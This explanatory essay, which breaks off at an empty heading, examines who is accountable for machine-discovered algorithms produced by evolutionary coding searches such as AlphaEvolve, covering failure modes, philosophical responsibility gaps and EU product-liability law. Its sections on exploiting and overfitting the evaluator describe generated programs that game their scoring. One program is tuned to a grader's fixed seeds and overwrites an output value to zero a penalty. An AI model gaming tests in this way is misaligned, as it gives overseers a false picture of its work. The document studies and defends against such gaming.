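# Accountability for deployed algorithms that no human designed

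## What a machine-discovered algorithm is

A machine-discovered algorithm, or discovered algorithm for short, is ordinary program code that an automated search generated and kept because it scored well on a test. People decide what the test measures and whether to use the winning program, but nobody works out how the program should do its job. Google has run one in its data centres since at least the spring of 2024, and firms in banking, logistics and online retail have since run searches of their own. If such a program fails, an investigator has no designer to ask how it was meant to handle the situation. Somebody else has to answer for the failure, and the rules in law, publishing, software supply and auditing for deciding who that is were mostly developed for code that a person wrote.

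Engineers have searched for designs in this way for decades. In genetic programming, one form of the technique, a computer alters and recombines programs, tests the results and keeps the best. NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried an antenna whose crooked wire shape came from an evolutionary search. In 2023 Google DeepMind used AlphaDev, a system that learned by trial and error to assemble machine instructions, to find shorter routines for sorting very short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them. Genetic programming was limited because people had to write the rules for altering programs by hand, and those rules often failed to capture the specifics of the problem. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system of the same name that uses large language models to alter programs instead of hand-written rules. The system can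 change hundreds of lines across a whole file, while its predecessor, FunSearch, changed a single function of at most 20 lines.

### The search loop

AlphaEvolve belongs to a class of systems that *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls evolutionary coding agents. All of them run the same loop. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a concrete case from a warehouse in Poland, where the logistics company FM Logistic wanted shorter routes for the workers who drive electric trucks among more than 17,700 picking locations.

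The search began with a seed program, the initial code to be improved. FM Logistic used its existing routing algorithm, which built each route one step at a time by taking whatever looked best at that moment. AlphaEvolve then generated variants. In each round, the system picks a parent program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, including some earlier programs and their scores in the prompt. The model returns edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies these edits to produce a new candidate.

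FM Logistic's evaluator, the program that scores candidates, then ran each one on 60 representative picking tours and measured the average distance travelled per pick. It also penalized candidates for overloading a forklift, missing a pending order, assigning the same box twice, serving newer orders ahead of older ones, or taking too long to compute. The system stored each candidate with its score and drew later parents largely from the high scorers, while keeping some variety so that the search did not settle too early on one idea. After repeating this loop for thousands of candidates, the company had an algorithm 10.4% more efficient than the old one. The new algorithm now runs in production.

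*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in its account of the same system, notes that the evaluator usually belongs to the user. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that in Google's commercial version, the customer's own machine fetches candidates from Google, runs the evaluator wherever the customer chooses and sends back the scores. Most commercial searches therefore involve two organisations: the adopter, which runs the search and deploys the winning code, and the search service, which supplies the models and software that generate the candidates. Google fills both roles when the search is for its own data centres.

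A machine-discovered algorithm need not contain anything new. It counts as discovered because an automated search selected its logic by score, without a person choosing it. A better score may come from a new algorithmic idea, but it may also come from retuning numbers in an old one, recombining techniques the language model learned in training, or exploiting quirks of the test. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 search runs and labelled every edit, and the most common kind was a change to numerical settings.

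Chance also strongly affects which program wins. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each one, sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The replays nearly always ran, and the median replay recovered 76% of the original score, but they almost never reproduced the original program. An adopter who loses track of how a program arose therefore cannot count on rerunning the search to find out.

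### Readable code without a designer's reasons

Programmers now get much of their code from AI assistants, and that code also has no human author in the literal sense. It differs from a discovered algorithm in what the person specifies. Someone who asks an assistant for a function that sorts invoices by due date has already decided how the program should behave, and can check the result against that decision. In a search, the person specifies a score and leaves the behaviour open. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, call the programmer in this arrangement "a supervisor of synthesis, not the author of logic". The line is blurry, because a language model writes the text in both cases, and an assistant that keeps revising its code until some tests pass is already doing a small search. The word "discovered" applies less as the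 person's instructions fix more of the behaviour.

Machine-discovered algorithms also differ from neural networks that make decisions at run time, and Google's data centres contain an example of each. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes an algorithm used by Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in those data centres. The algorithm ranks machines partly by how long their current workloads are predicted to last. A learned model makes these predictions and revises them while the workloads run, so an engineer explaining a placement has to explain what the model predicted at that moment.

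Borg also uses a discovered algorithm, and Novikov and colleagues print it in full. It fits in a few lines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. The two ratios add up to 2 when the job would take equal shares of both resources, and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule penalises lopsided fits. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.4, because the job would take a fifth of each. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 2 cores beside 72 gigabytes of memory, and much of that memory would sit idle for want of processors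 to go with it. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources, and the purpose of the rule is to reduce them.

An engineer can read this code, test it and predict its output for any pair of numbers. It stays the same after release unless somebody changes it. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred it to a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

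The engineer cannot find a designer's reason for the details. The four terms carry equal weight because that version scored well. The lack of a reason is clearer in a rule that Dwivedula and colleagues found for web caches, which store recently used files to speed up websites. Their search tried 500 candidates, and the winner scores files to decide which one to discard. A file earns 20 points for each past access, loses one point for every 300 units of time since the last access and another for every 500 units of size, and loses 40 points if it is missing from a list of recently discarded files. It is sensible to keep files that people use often and discard those that are large or have not been used recently. But no one chose 300 over 250, and no one can say what would go wrong at 250 without running the experiment.

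The language models leave some comments in the code they write. In one AlphaEvolve run on matrix multiplication, the generated code included a comment that smaller starting values would encourage simpler solutions. Such comments don't supply the missing reasons, because the system kept the program for its score and would have kept it even if the comment had been wrong.

### Where such code runs

The data-centre rule is the best documented case. Google's engineers started the search from the rule already in production and scored candidates in a simulator built on past workloads. They checked the winner on recent data that the search had not used, then rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production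 for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The risk was unusually small because Borg uses the rule only to rank machines that it has already found able to run the job. A bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that lacks room for it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a later use in Spanner, Google's distributed database, where a discovered heuristic governs how the database merges its stored files in the background. It cut write amplification, the ratio of data physically written to data the user asked to store, by 20%. Google has also put the results into hardware. In 2025 AlphaEvolve rewrote an arithmetic circuit in the company's AI chips, known as TPUs, to remove unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still computed the right results, and other design software independently found the same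 saving. A year later Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, described a circuit, possibly the same one, as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of the next generation. Engineers can't restore the old circuit in a chip that is already installed, as they can restore an old scheduling rule.

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to run such a search. Klarna, a payments company, applied it to the code that trains one of its largest machine-learning models. Over three weeks the system went through nearly 6,000 candidates, and the resulting code doubled training speed and improved the model. Klarna's engineers said the search had found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". This is a borderline case under the definition, because the discovered code is a fixed program that produces a neural network. If that network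 later makes a bad decision, the cause may be the discovered training code, the data, or the training method that Klarna's staff chose before the search.

### Four meanings of responsibility

People use "responsible" for several relations, which can apply to different people or things when code fails. For example, a discovered scheduling rule might crowd too many jobs together during an unusual surge and take down a hospital's booking system for a morning. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the outage, including the rule, the surge and the evaluator that never included such a surge. Accountability is the duty to explain the failure, correct it and bear its consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm. Whether the hospital has a claim depends on the law and on its contract. Credit is recognition for a result, and it may go to people who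 owe the hospital nothing, such as the researchers who published the rule.

Accountability and liability are the easiest to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay displaces the question of who must answer for the harm. A company can settle a claim without finding out what went wrong, and the same rule can then fail again.

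*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines two accounts of accountability. The first, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, starts from blame, which requires both a causal contribution and a fault. The second, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the injured public, which can demand an explanation, pass judgment and sometimes impose a penalty. In this second sense, an institution may designate someone as accountable because of their position, their means or their ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. The distinction matters for discovered algorithms because they have no human designer, the person on whom blame would most naturally fall, but a regulator can still summon the company.

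### The responsibility gap and the many hands

The argument that there may be no one to hold responsible for what a learning machine does dates from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its first premise is that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual settles who has control by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for what happens within the specification, and the manufacturer for departures from it. This division no longer works when a machine changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, at considerable financial loss, and the manufacturer could not have predicted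 the lift's behaviour. Blaming people for what they could not control would be unjust, so society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in which no one can justly be held responsible.

Matthias names genetic programming among the techniques that create the responsibility gap, and considers it especially troubling. In genetic programming, the programmer does not write the program, and ends up with software whose exact code they do not know and are "unable to check for errors".

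That passage reads like a description of AlphaEvolve, but the argument only partly applies to discovered algorithms. Most of Matthias's examples keep learning while in use, as the lift does, whereas a discovered algorithm normally stops changing before release. Its code can also be inspected. Matthias says a traditional programmer can examine the program, change individual statements and explain how it works. Google's engineers can do the first two with their scheduling rule, and can explain much of how it works after ten minutes of algebra. It is less clear how far this holds for a program of several hundred lines, and Klarna's rewrites are probably a harder case than Google's formula.

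Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle the tasks. This premise is even weaker. Google and FM Logistic both had working rules written by people and could have kept them, but replaced them for gains of 0.7% and 10.4%. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning of the dangers.

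The worry that so many people shared control that none of them will accept responsibility fits the facts better than Matthias's fear that nobody had enough control. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this older worry in 1996 as the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to say whose contribution caused the harm, and each can point to the others. It is one of her four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper and colleagues restate. The other three are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

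Many people contributed to the algorithm at the Polish warehouse. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria credit four people at FM Logistic, ten at Google and unnamed partners at Google DeepMind. That count excludes whoever trained the language models or wrote the original routing code. If a truck left the depot overloaded, the fault might lie in the penalty for exceeding capacity, the choice of 60 tours, the generated code or the decision to switch it on.

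The usual reply to both arguments is that people still make the important decisions, because they choose the goal and the test and decide whether to release the result. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". Choosing a goal can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes months spent uncovering the constraints that would steer the search towards valid solutions. Dmitrii Batkovich, an engineering director at the programming-tools company JetBrains, says of the company's own searches that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

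This is a strong answer to Matthias, because a company that writes the evaluator, reads the winning code and switches it on has three points of control and could have stopped at any of them. It is a weaker answer to Nissenbaum, because the three decisions may belong to different people or firms. There is also a difficulty that neither of them quite describes. Choosing a test does not mean foreseeing everything that will pass it, and an engineer who approves a rewrite that no colleague would have attempted is relying far more on the score than on an understanding of the design. That engineer can be asked to answer for the release, but how good the answer is will depend on what the test covered.

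## Who decides what during the search, and how the result fails

People make ten decisions between the first description of a problem and the release of the winning code. When a company runs AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, it makes eight of them as the adopter and shares the other two with Google, the search service.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Adopter | What the language models read about the task |
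| Seed program | Adopter | Where the search starts |
| Editable region | Adopter | Which lines of code the search may change |
| Evaluator | Adopter | What counts as a better program |
| Test cases | Adopter | The conditions in which candidates earn their scores |
| Language models | Google supplies them, in a configurable mixture | What kinds of edits the candidates contain |
| Selection rule | Google's software, working on the adopter's scores | Which candidates become parents |
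| Held-out test | Adopter | Whether the winner works on cases outside the search |
| Review | Adopter | Whether anyone reads and understands the code |
| Release | Adopter | Whether the code goes into production |

The evaluator matters most, because the program it scores highest wins. *Quantify the optimization target*, part of Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve documentation, requires a score that software can compute for every candidate "with no human intervention". AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person has to judge each solution by eye. Human judgement can still contribute indirectly if an expert compares pairs of outputs and a statistical model fitted to those choices supplies the score. The evaluator runs on the customer's side, so Google can generate thousands of candidates without seeing the tests they have to pass.

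The documentation also asks customers to keep each evaluation to roughly ten minutes, to keep the search moving, and to run the full evaluation only on promising candidates. Some properties take much longer to observe. An engineer who cares how quickly a program wears out a storage drive must find a fast proxy for wear or leave wear out of the score.

An editable region can be a single function or a large part of a codebase. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a search system built at Huawei, and applies it to OR-Tools, Google's open-source optimisation library of about 680,000 lines. The researchers let the AI agent edit four files totalling 5,073 lines, and the agent chose which functions inside them to rewrite. The restriction kept patches short enough to review and stopped the agent from altering the evaluator or the test problems. After 50 rounds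 the patched solver scored 13.2% better than the original, though this was measured on the same 300 problems used to score candidates during the search.

Google makes fewer of the decisions. It supplies the models and the software that runs the search, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. But the adopter can influence even how programs are selected, because its evaluator may return several scores. If it returns accuracy and speed, the database keeps the best program on each, and later parents come from both. Google advises returning no more than five scores. With more, almost every candidate is unbeaten on some combination of scores, and the search loses direction.

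### Goals that change during the search

The adopter can take each decision in the table more than once. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, published in May 2026, followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They started with a short run, looked at the results, changed the goal and started again, and began a run of several days only once the set-up seemed sound.

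In one exchange, a participant and a member of the Google team that provided the search changed what counted as a good answer. The participant wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat slices as possible. The score rewarded only complete solutions, so a near miss scored no better than a hopeless attempt, and nothing guided the search toward a solution. The participant proposed giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The Google team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones.

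The interface also included an AI assistant that drafted the problem statement, the seed program and the evaluator from a short description, and a second AI tool that checked the draft for known loopholes. This let people who seldom write code run searches. One participant did not know for some time that they could edit the drafts by hand, and another complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". The adopter is still accountable for an evaluator that an assistant drafted, even though the person who approved it may never have read it closely.

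Participants found it hard to tell their own experiments apart and asked for a tree showing how each differed from the last. An investigator would have the same difficulty, since the evaluator that picked the released program may not be the version anybody remembers approving. The study cannot show how often this happens in industry, because its participants were mathematicians without strict computing budgets, and engineers at a company like FM Logistic probably write more of the set-up themselves. But revising a score after seeing what it produces is a sensible way to work anywhere, and it means the search partly shapes what the adopter intends.

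### Exploiting the evaluator

A discovered algorithm can fail in four ways that result from these decisions. It can exploit the evaluator, overfit the evaluator's test cases, sacrifice a property that nobody measured, or run in conditions that did not exist during the search.

A program exploits the evaluator when it raises its score without doing the task better. Participants in the mathematicians' study ran into this constantly. In one run, the winning code defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a subtler version, in which a problem requires a function to stay positive everywhere but the evaluator can check only finitely many points. A search can then find functions that are positive at every checked point and negative in between.

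Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends that the adopter keep the scoring code in a file the language model cannot see, reject candidates containing commands that could inspect or alter their surroundings, and run each program twice on the same input to confirm it gives the same answer. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably memorised the result. These checks catch tricks somebody has already thought of, and one participant in the mathematicians' study said that closing the loopholes "takes a lot of effort".

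Crude exploits are unlikely to reach production, because a program that redefines length does no useful work and someone will notice. A program that does the job fairly well but gets its last few points from a quirk of the scoring is more dangerous, because its behaviour looks normal. Part of its measured advantage over the old code isn't real.

### Fitting the test cases

Google's list also recommends fixed random seeds, which make a simulator produce the same cases every time, so the same candidate always earns the same score. This removes luck from the comparison, but it also lets the search fit those particular cases. The list also advises testing winners on held-out data afterwards.

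Ai and colleagues measured how much difference it makes when the search can read those cases. The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals, one from each of five families, for qualities such as smoothness and closeness to the true signal. They compared three systems: CORAL, in which a coding agent both directs the search and writes the candidates; a four-agent version of CORAL; and their own EvoTrias. In the exposed setting, each system could read the evaluator's source code, and its instructions pointed it to that code. In the protected setting, the instructions forbade reading the code and software blocked attempts. Each system ran three times in each setting.

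The researchers then scored the final programs on 25 new signals from the same five families and on 20 signals from new distributions, which included five other families, other kinds of noise and different lengths. The table shows how much exposure added to the average score. Typical scores were between 0.65 and 0.8.

| System | Original signals | New signals, same families | New distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
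| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Exposure raised the original score for every system, but on average nine-tenths of that advantage disappeared on new distributions. An adopter choosing by the original score would have expected a clearly better filter but received one that was hardly better. The two small losses in the last column are less certain because each figure rests on three runs per setting, and scores can vary between runs. In another of the paper's comparisons, scores from repeated runs of single-agent CORAL on this task had a standard deviation of 0.059.

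Reading the evaluator can also help legitimately, because the source code explains the task and the scoring rule. That may be why single-agent CORAL kept half of its gain. In the same comparison on packing 26 circles into a square, exposing the evaluator changed scores by less than 1%. The test case in that problem is the whole task, so a solution doesn't have to generalise to anything else.

One program from an exposed CORAL run does this fitting by guessing which of the five families a signal belongs to and sending it to a routine tuned for that family. According to a comment in the code, the settings were "tuned per signal type against the grader's fixed seeds". The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on new distributions. A program from a protected EvoTrias run, which estimates the noise level and rate of variation from the signal itself, scored 0.719 on the original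 signals and 0.730 on the new distributions.

The exposed program also contains an exploit. It replaces the last value of its output with the last value of the noisy input, which sets one of the evaluator's penalties for lag to zero. New signals could not reveal this, because the researchers scored all three sets with the same code. A held-out test detects fitting to the original tests, but it misses loopholes in the scoring rule if it uses the same rule. Reading the program would have caught both problems, because its comments come close to stating them, but other programs may fit their tests without comments that show it.

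A search can overfit its test cases even without access to their contents. If thousands of candidates are scored on the same 60 warehouse tours, the winner's score will be partly luck. The protected runs show little sign of this, as two of the three systems scored slightly higher on new distributions than on the original signals. But EvoTrias proposed only 50 candidates per run, and Klarna's search went through more than a hundred times as many. A lucky winner is more likely when there are more candidates, so a commercial adopter has a stronger need for a held-out test. It also has to use that test sparingly, because engineers who keep adjusting the search until a winner passes are fitting it to the held-out cases too.

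### Hard gates, soft penalties and missing tests

Google's documentation gives conflicting advice about how to score incorrect candidates. *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers to give a failing score to any candidate that produces wrong or infeasible results, however fast or efficient it is. Google Cloud calls this the main defence against gaming the metric. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* instead tells them to give partial credit. Even when a candidate breaks a hard system limit, the penalty should shrink as the candidate gets closer to obeying it. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8, because a score of zero would discard the information that it was nearly right.

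Both recommendations make sense, but at different stages. Partial credit helps guide the search, as it did for the mathematician slicing edges, and a gate keeps an unacceptable program out of production. They conflict only if the same score is used to guide the search and to pick the program for release. An adopter can use penalties during the search and then accept only winners with no violations. One of the mathematicians asked for exactly this, "the best score that has no violations".

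Suppose a company that makes home batteries searches for a rule that sets the charging current. Its evaluator computes

score = −minutes − *w* × violation

where minutes is the time a full charge takes at room temperature, violation measures how far the rule exceeds the safe current in any test, and *w* is a weight that an engineer chooses. One test takes place below freezing. Fast charging at such temperatures can deposit metallic lithium inside a cell and eventually short-circuit it.

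The search produces two rules. Rule A charges gently, takes 62 minutes and never exceeds the safe current, so it scores −62 whatever the weight *w*. Rule B charges hard, takes 48 minutes and has a violation of 1 in the freezing test, so it wins with a score of −58 when *w* = 10 but loses with −68 when *w* = 20. The ranking flips at *w* = 14 because rule B saves 14 minutes.

Google Cloud warns that a search may learn to incur a penalty when that raises the score, and recommends raising the penalty's weight substantially. The engineer cannot know how high is enough, because that depends on rules the search has not found yet. If the search later produced a rule with the same violation and a charging time of 30 minutes, that rule would score −50 at *w* = 20, and rule A would lose again. A hard gate would reject both fast rules at any weight.

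Now suppose that nobody included the freezing test. The evaluator records no violation for rule B, which scores −48 against −62, wins at any weight, and passes the hard gate. The company sees that rule B charges the battery 14 minutes faster with no recorded violations, and releases it. That winter, a battery in an unheated garage charges at full current every night until a cell short-circuits and the house burns down.

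Google's models generated rule B in this example, but Google could not have detected the danger from anything it received, because the scores showed no problem. The engineers who chose the weight had argued over a number that made no difference. The decisive choice was the list of test temperatures, and whoever wrote it may not have thought of it as a safety decision.

A programmer who forgets about cold weather may still write a cautious rule out of habit. A search removes that caution whenever it worsens the score. Rule A's caution takes 14 minutes and brings no benefit that the evaluator records, so selection favours rules without it. A separate cold-weather check in the seed program would be only slightly safer, because if no test triggers the check, a candidate that deletes it scores just as well, and the deletion can survive by accident. The company could prevent this by putting the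 check outside the editable region, much as Google kept the check for room on a machine outside its scheduling rule.

The same code could also cause the same fire because of a later decision. If the company sold batteries only in southern Spain when it ran the search, leaving out freezing temperatures would have been reasonable. If it then expanded to Norway without repeating the tests, the failure would come from the change in operating conditions. Investigators would then need to ask who approved the expansion, a decision made months or years after the search.

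Such faults can lie dormant for a long time in code of any origin. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's report on an outage of its email and office services in November 2026. In July the company had shipped a fix containing a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, which did not occur for more than three months. Then traffic from one service moved onto servers it shared with another, when nearly 14% of their capacity was already out of use and the American working day was at its peak. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Engineers normally undo a recent change when something breaks, but this change was too old for that to help.

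A discovered algorithm has no author who can say what load it was meant to handle. The nearest substitute is the range of conditions in its test cases. Adopters have some warning before the algorithm runs under untested conditions only if they know that range and monitor whether live conditions stay within it.

### What is known about failures in production

Google and its customers have published accounts of discovered algorithms in use, and none mentions a production failure traced to one. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies tend to publish their successes and most customers have had access to AlphaEvolve for only a few months. An outage report can also identify a faulty change without mentioning that a search produced it.

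There is far more evidence about ordinary code written with AI assistants, but much of that evidence is poor, and it concerns a different kind of program.

The best-known incidents blamed on AI are disputed or turned out to have other causes. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents linked a run of serious outages partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Woodruff, Amazon responded that AI-written code had caused none of them. In November 2026, flights were grounded across the United States, and several large banks and Microsoft's services failed, all within days of each other. Many people suspected AI. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its outage. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that the grounding of flights was eventually blamed on newly installed fibre-optic cable.

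AI contributed indirectly to the bank outages. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that AI tools had found so many security flaws that technical staff were rushing out repairs, some of which broke other systems. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini, "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." An engineer who approves a discovered algorithm based on its score is in much the same position.

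*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies said they had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of respondents said they see more incidents once AI-generated code ships. Undo sells debugging tools and New Relic sells monitoring software, so both profit when companies worry about these incidents. The surveys also measure what managers believe. A company that uses AI for most of its code will link most of its incidents to AI, even if the code is no worse than before.

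Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analyzed activity records. *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes its finding that the probability of a production incident per merged code change had "more than tripled". Woodruff reports the company's figure as a 242.7% rise on teams that use AI heavily, based on data from about 22,000 developers. This is better evidence than a survey, but it relates incidents to how much a team uses AI and doesn't show whether AI wrote the code that failed. Teams that adopt AI quickly may also be merging larger changes, reviewing them less carefully or working on newer products.

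*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering that question. The researchers, all at Google, tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large company over the year to April 2026. The company's tools recorded who or what produced each piece of text as it was written, so the researchers could compare AI-generated and human-written code in the same codebase. AI-generated C++ changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human ones and received nearly twice as many comments that had to be resolved before approval. After the changes were merged, engineers reversed the AI-generated ones about 0.9 times as often as the human ones.

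That result doesn't fit easily with a tripling of incidents, but one study counts reversals and the other counts incidents. A fault like Microsoft's can stay in production for months without anyone reversing it. The company in Tran and colleagues' study also has unusually thorough review and automated testing, which probably stop many bad changes that would get through elsewhere. Their study deserves more weight than the surveys or Faros AI's comparison of teams on the narrower question of whether AI-written code breaks more often than human code after the same checks.

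Their less prominent finding is more relevant to discovered algorithms. Over the year, the computation required by functions written mostly by AI grew by about 31% and their memory use by about 36%, compared with 25% on both measures for functions written mostly by people. The code had passed review and automated checks, which caught most serious errors but missed the extra computation and memory use. When the researchers gave a model specific feedback about wasteful patterns, warnings about those patterns fell by 11.1%.

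## Product liability for a defect nobody wrote

Product liability law lets someone harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer. The liability is usually strict, which means the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. In the battery example, the homeowner must show that a home battery that charges at full current in freezing weather is not safe enough, and that charging this way started the fire. Neither point depends on whether a programmer or a search produced the charging rule.

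Strict liability therefore works better for discovered algorithms than a rule that requires proof of fault. But it leaves out some losses, it is unclear how it applies to the search service, and in much of the United States the claimant must show how the product could have been designed better.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. It applies to products first sold or put to use in the Union from 9 December 2026. Products on the market before that date stay under the old rules, even if they cause an accident years later. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which excluded that day, so in May the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

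A directive takes effect through national laws, and many of these are late. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria had published a draft but sent no bill to parliament, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November. So at least four of the 27 countries are ready, and some of the others will almost certainly miss the deadline. In a country that misses it, an injured person cannot normally sue a company on the Directive alone. The old national law still applies, though judges must interpret it in line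 with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

Under the old rules, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The Directive settles this by defining software as a product, whether it is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as an online service. The definition doesn't depend on how the code was produced.

The definition of a manufacturer is just as broad. It covers anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or manufactured, sells one under their own name, or makes one for their own use. The battery company fits several of these descriptions. A company "has a product designed" whether it hires an engineer or runs a search. The last category matters because many adopters of discovered algorithms never sell the code. A company that searches for a better scheduling rule and runs it only in its own data centres still counts as a manufacturer.

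A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, who will use it, what instructions come with it and which other products it will be connected to. A garage below freezing is a foreseeable place for a home battery in most of Europe. A warning in the manual not to charge the battery in the cold would not necessarily protect the company from liability, because under the Directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

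Under another recital of the Directive, a company that builds a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should still be liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This recital is aimed at products that keep learning after they are sold, like Matthias's lift. A discovered algorithm stays fixed, so its manufacturer has a weaker excuse because it could have tested the finished code before release.

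### Proving the defect

The homeowner whose garage burned down knows very little about charging software. The Directive helps in two ways, starting with disclosure. Once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the company must hand over the relevant evidence it holds. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling something new. The homeowner would learn much more from a list of the temperatures at which the evaluator tested the candidates than from a database of several thousand candidates.

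This duty applies only to the parties in the case. National law governs evidence held by anyone else, and the rules vary. A homeowner who sues only the battery company may therefore have trouble obtaining any records Google has of the search. That is not a serious problem here, because the battery company wrote the test list, but it would matter more if the dispute were about how a particular line entered the code.

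The homeowner can also rely on presumptions, which the company may rebut. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, and a battery that catches fire while charging in its usual place is fairly similar. The homeowner would have to show that the fire began in the battery, but might then win without anyone examining the charging code.

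A further presumption is meant for complicated technology. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, and shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The recitals mention machine learning, and cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A short discovered algorithm may not qualify. The homeowner's expert can run the charging rule at ten degrees below zero and measure the current it requests, so a judge could reasonably find that proof is not excessively difficult. The homeowner would then lose the presumption but have direct proof. A claimant facing hundreds of lines of unfamiliar code, with a fault that appears only under a rare combination of conditions, would have a better argument for the presumption.

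Countries may apply this presumption differently. Reed Smith notes that the proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, and predicts that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe before the claimant has proved any defect. That prediction overstates the Directive, which still requires the claimant to show that a defect is likely, and Jones Day is writing for companies that might have to defend these claims. But it is still uncertain how the presumptions work. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), the European Justice Forum, a Brussels group that represents business interests, has asked the European Commission to explain them.

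### Defences and time limits

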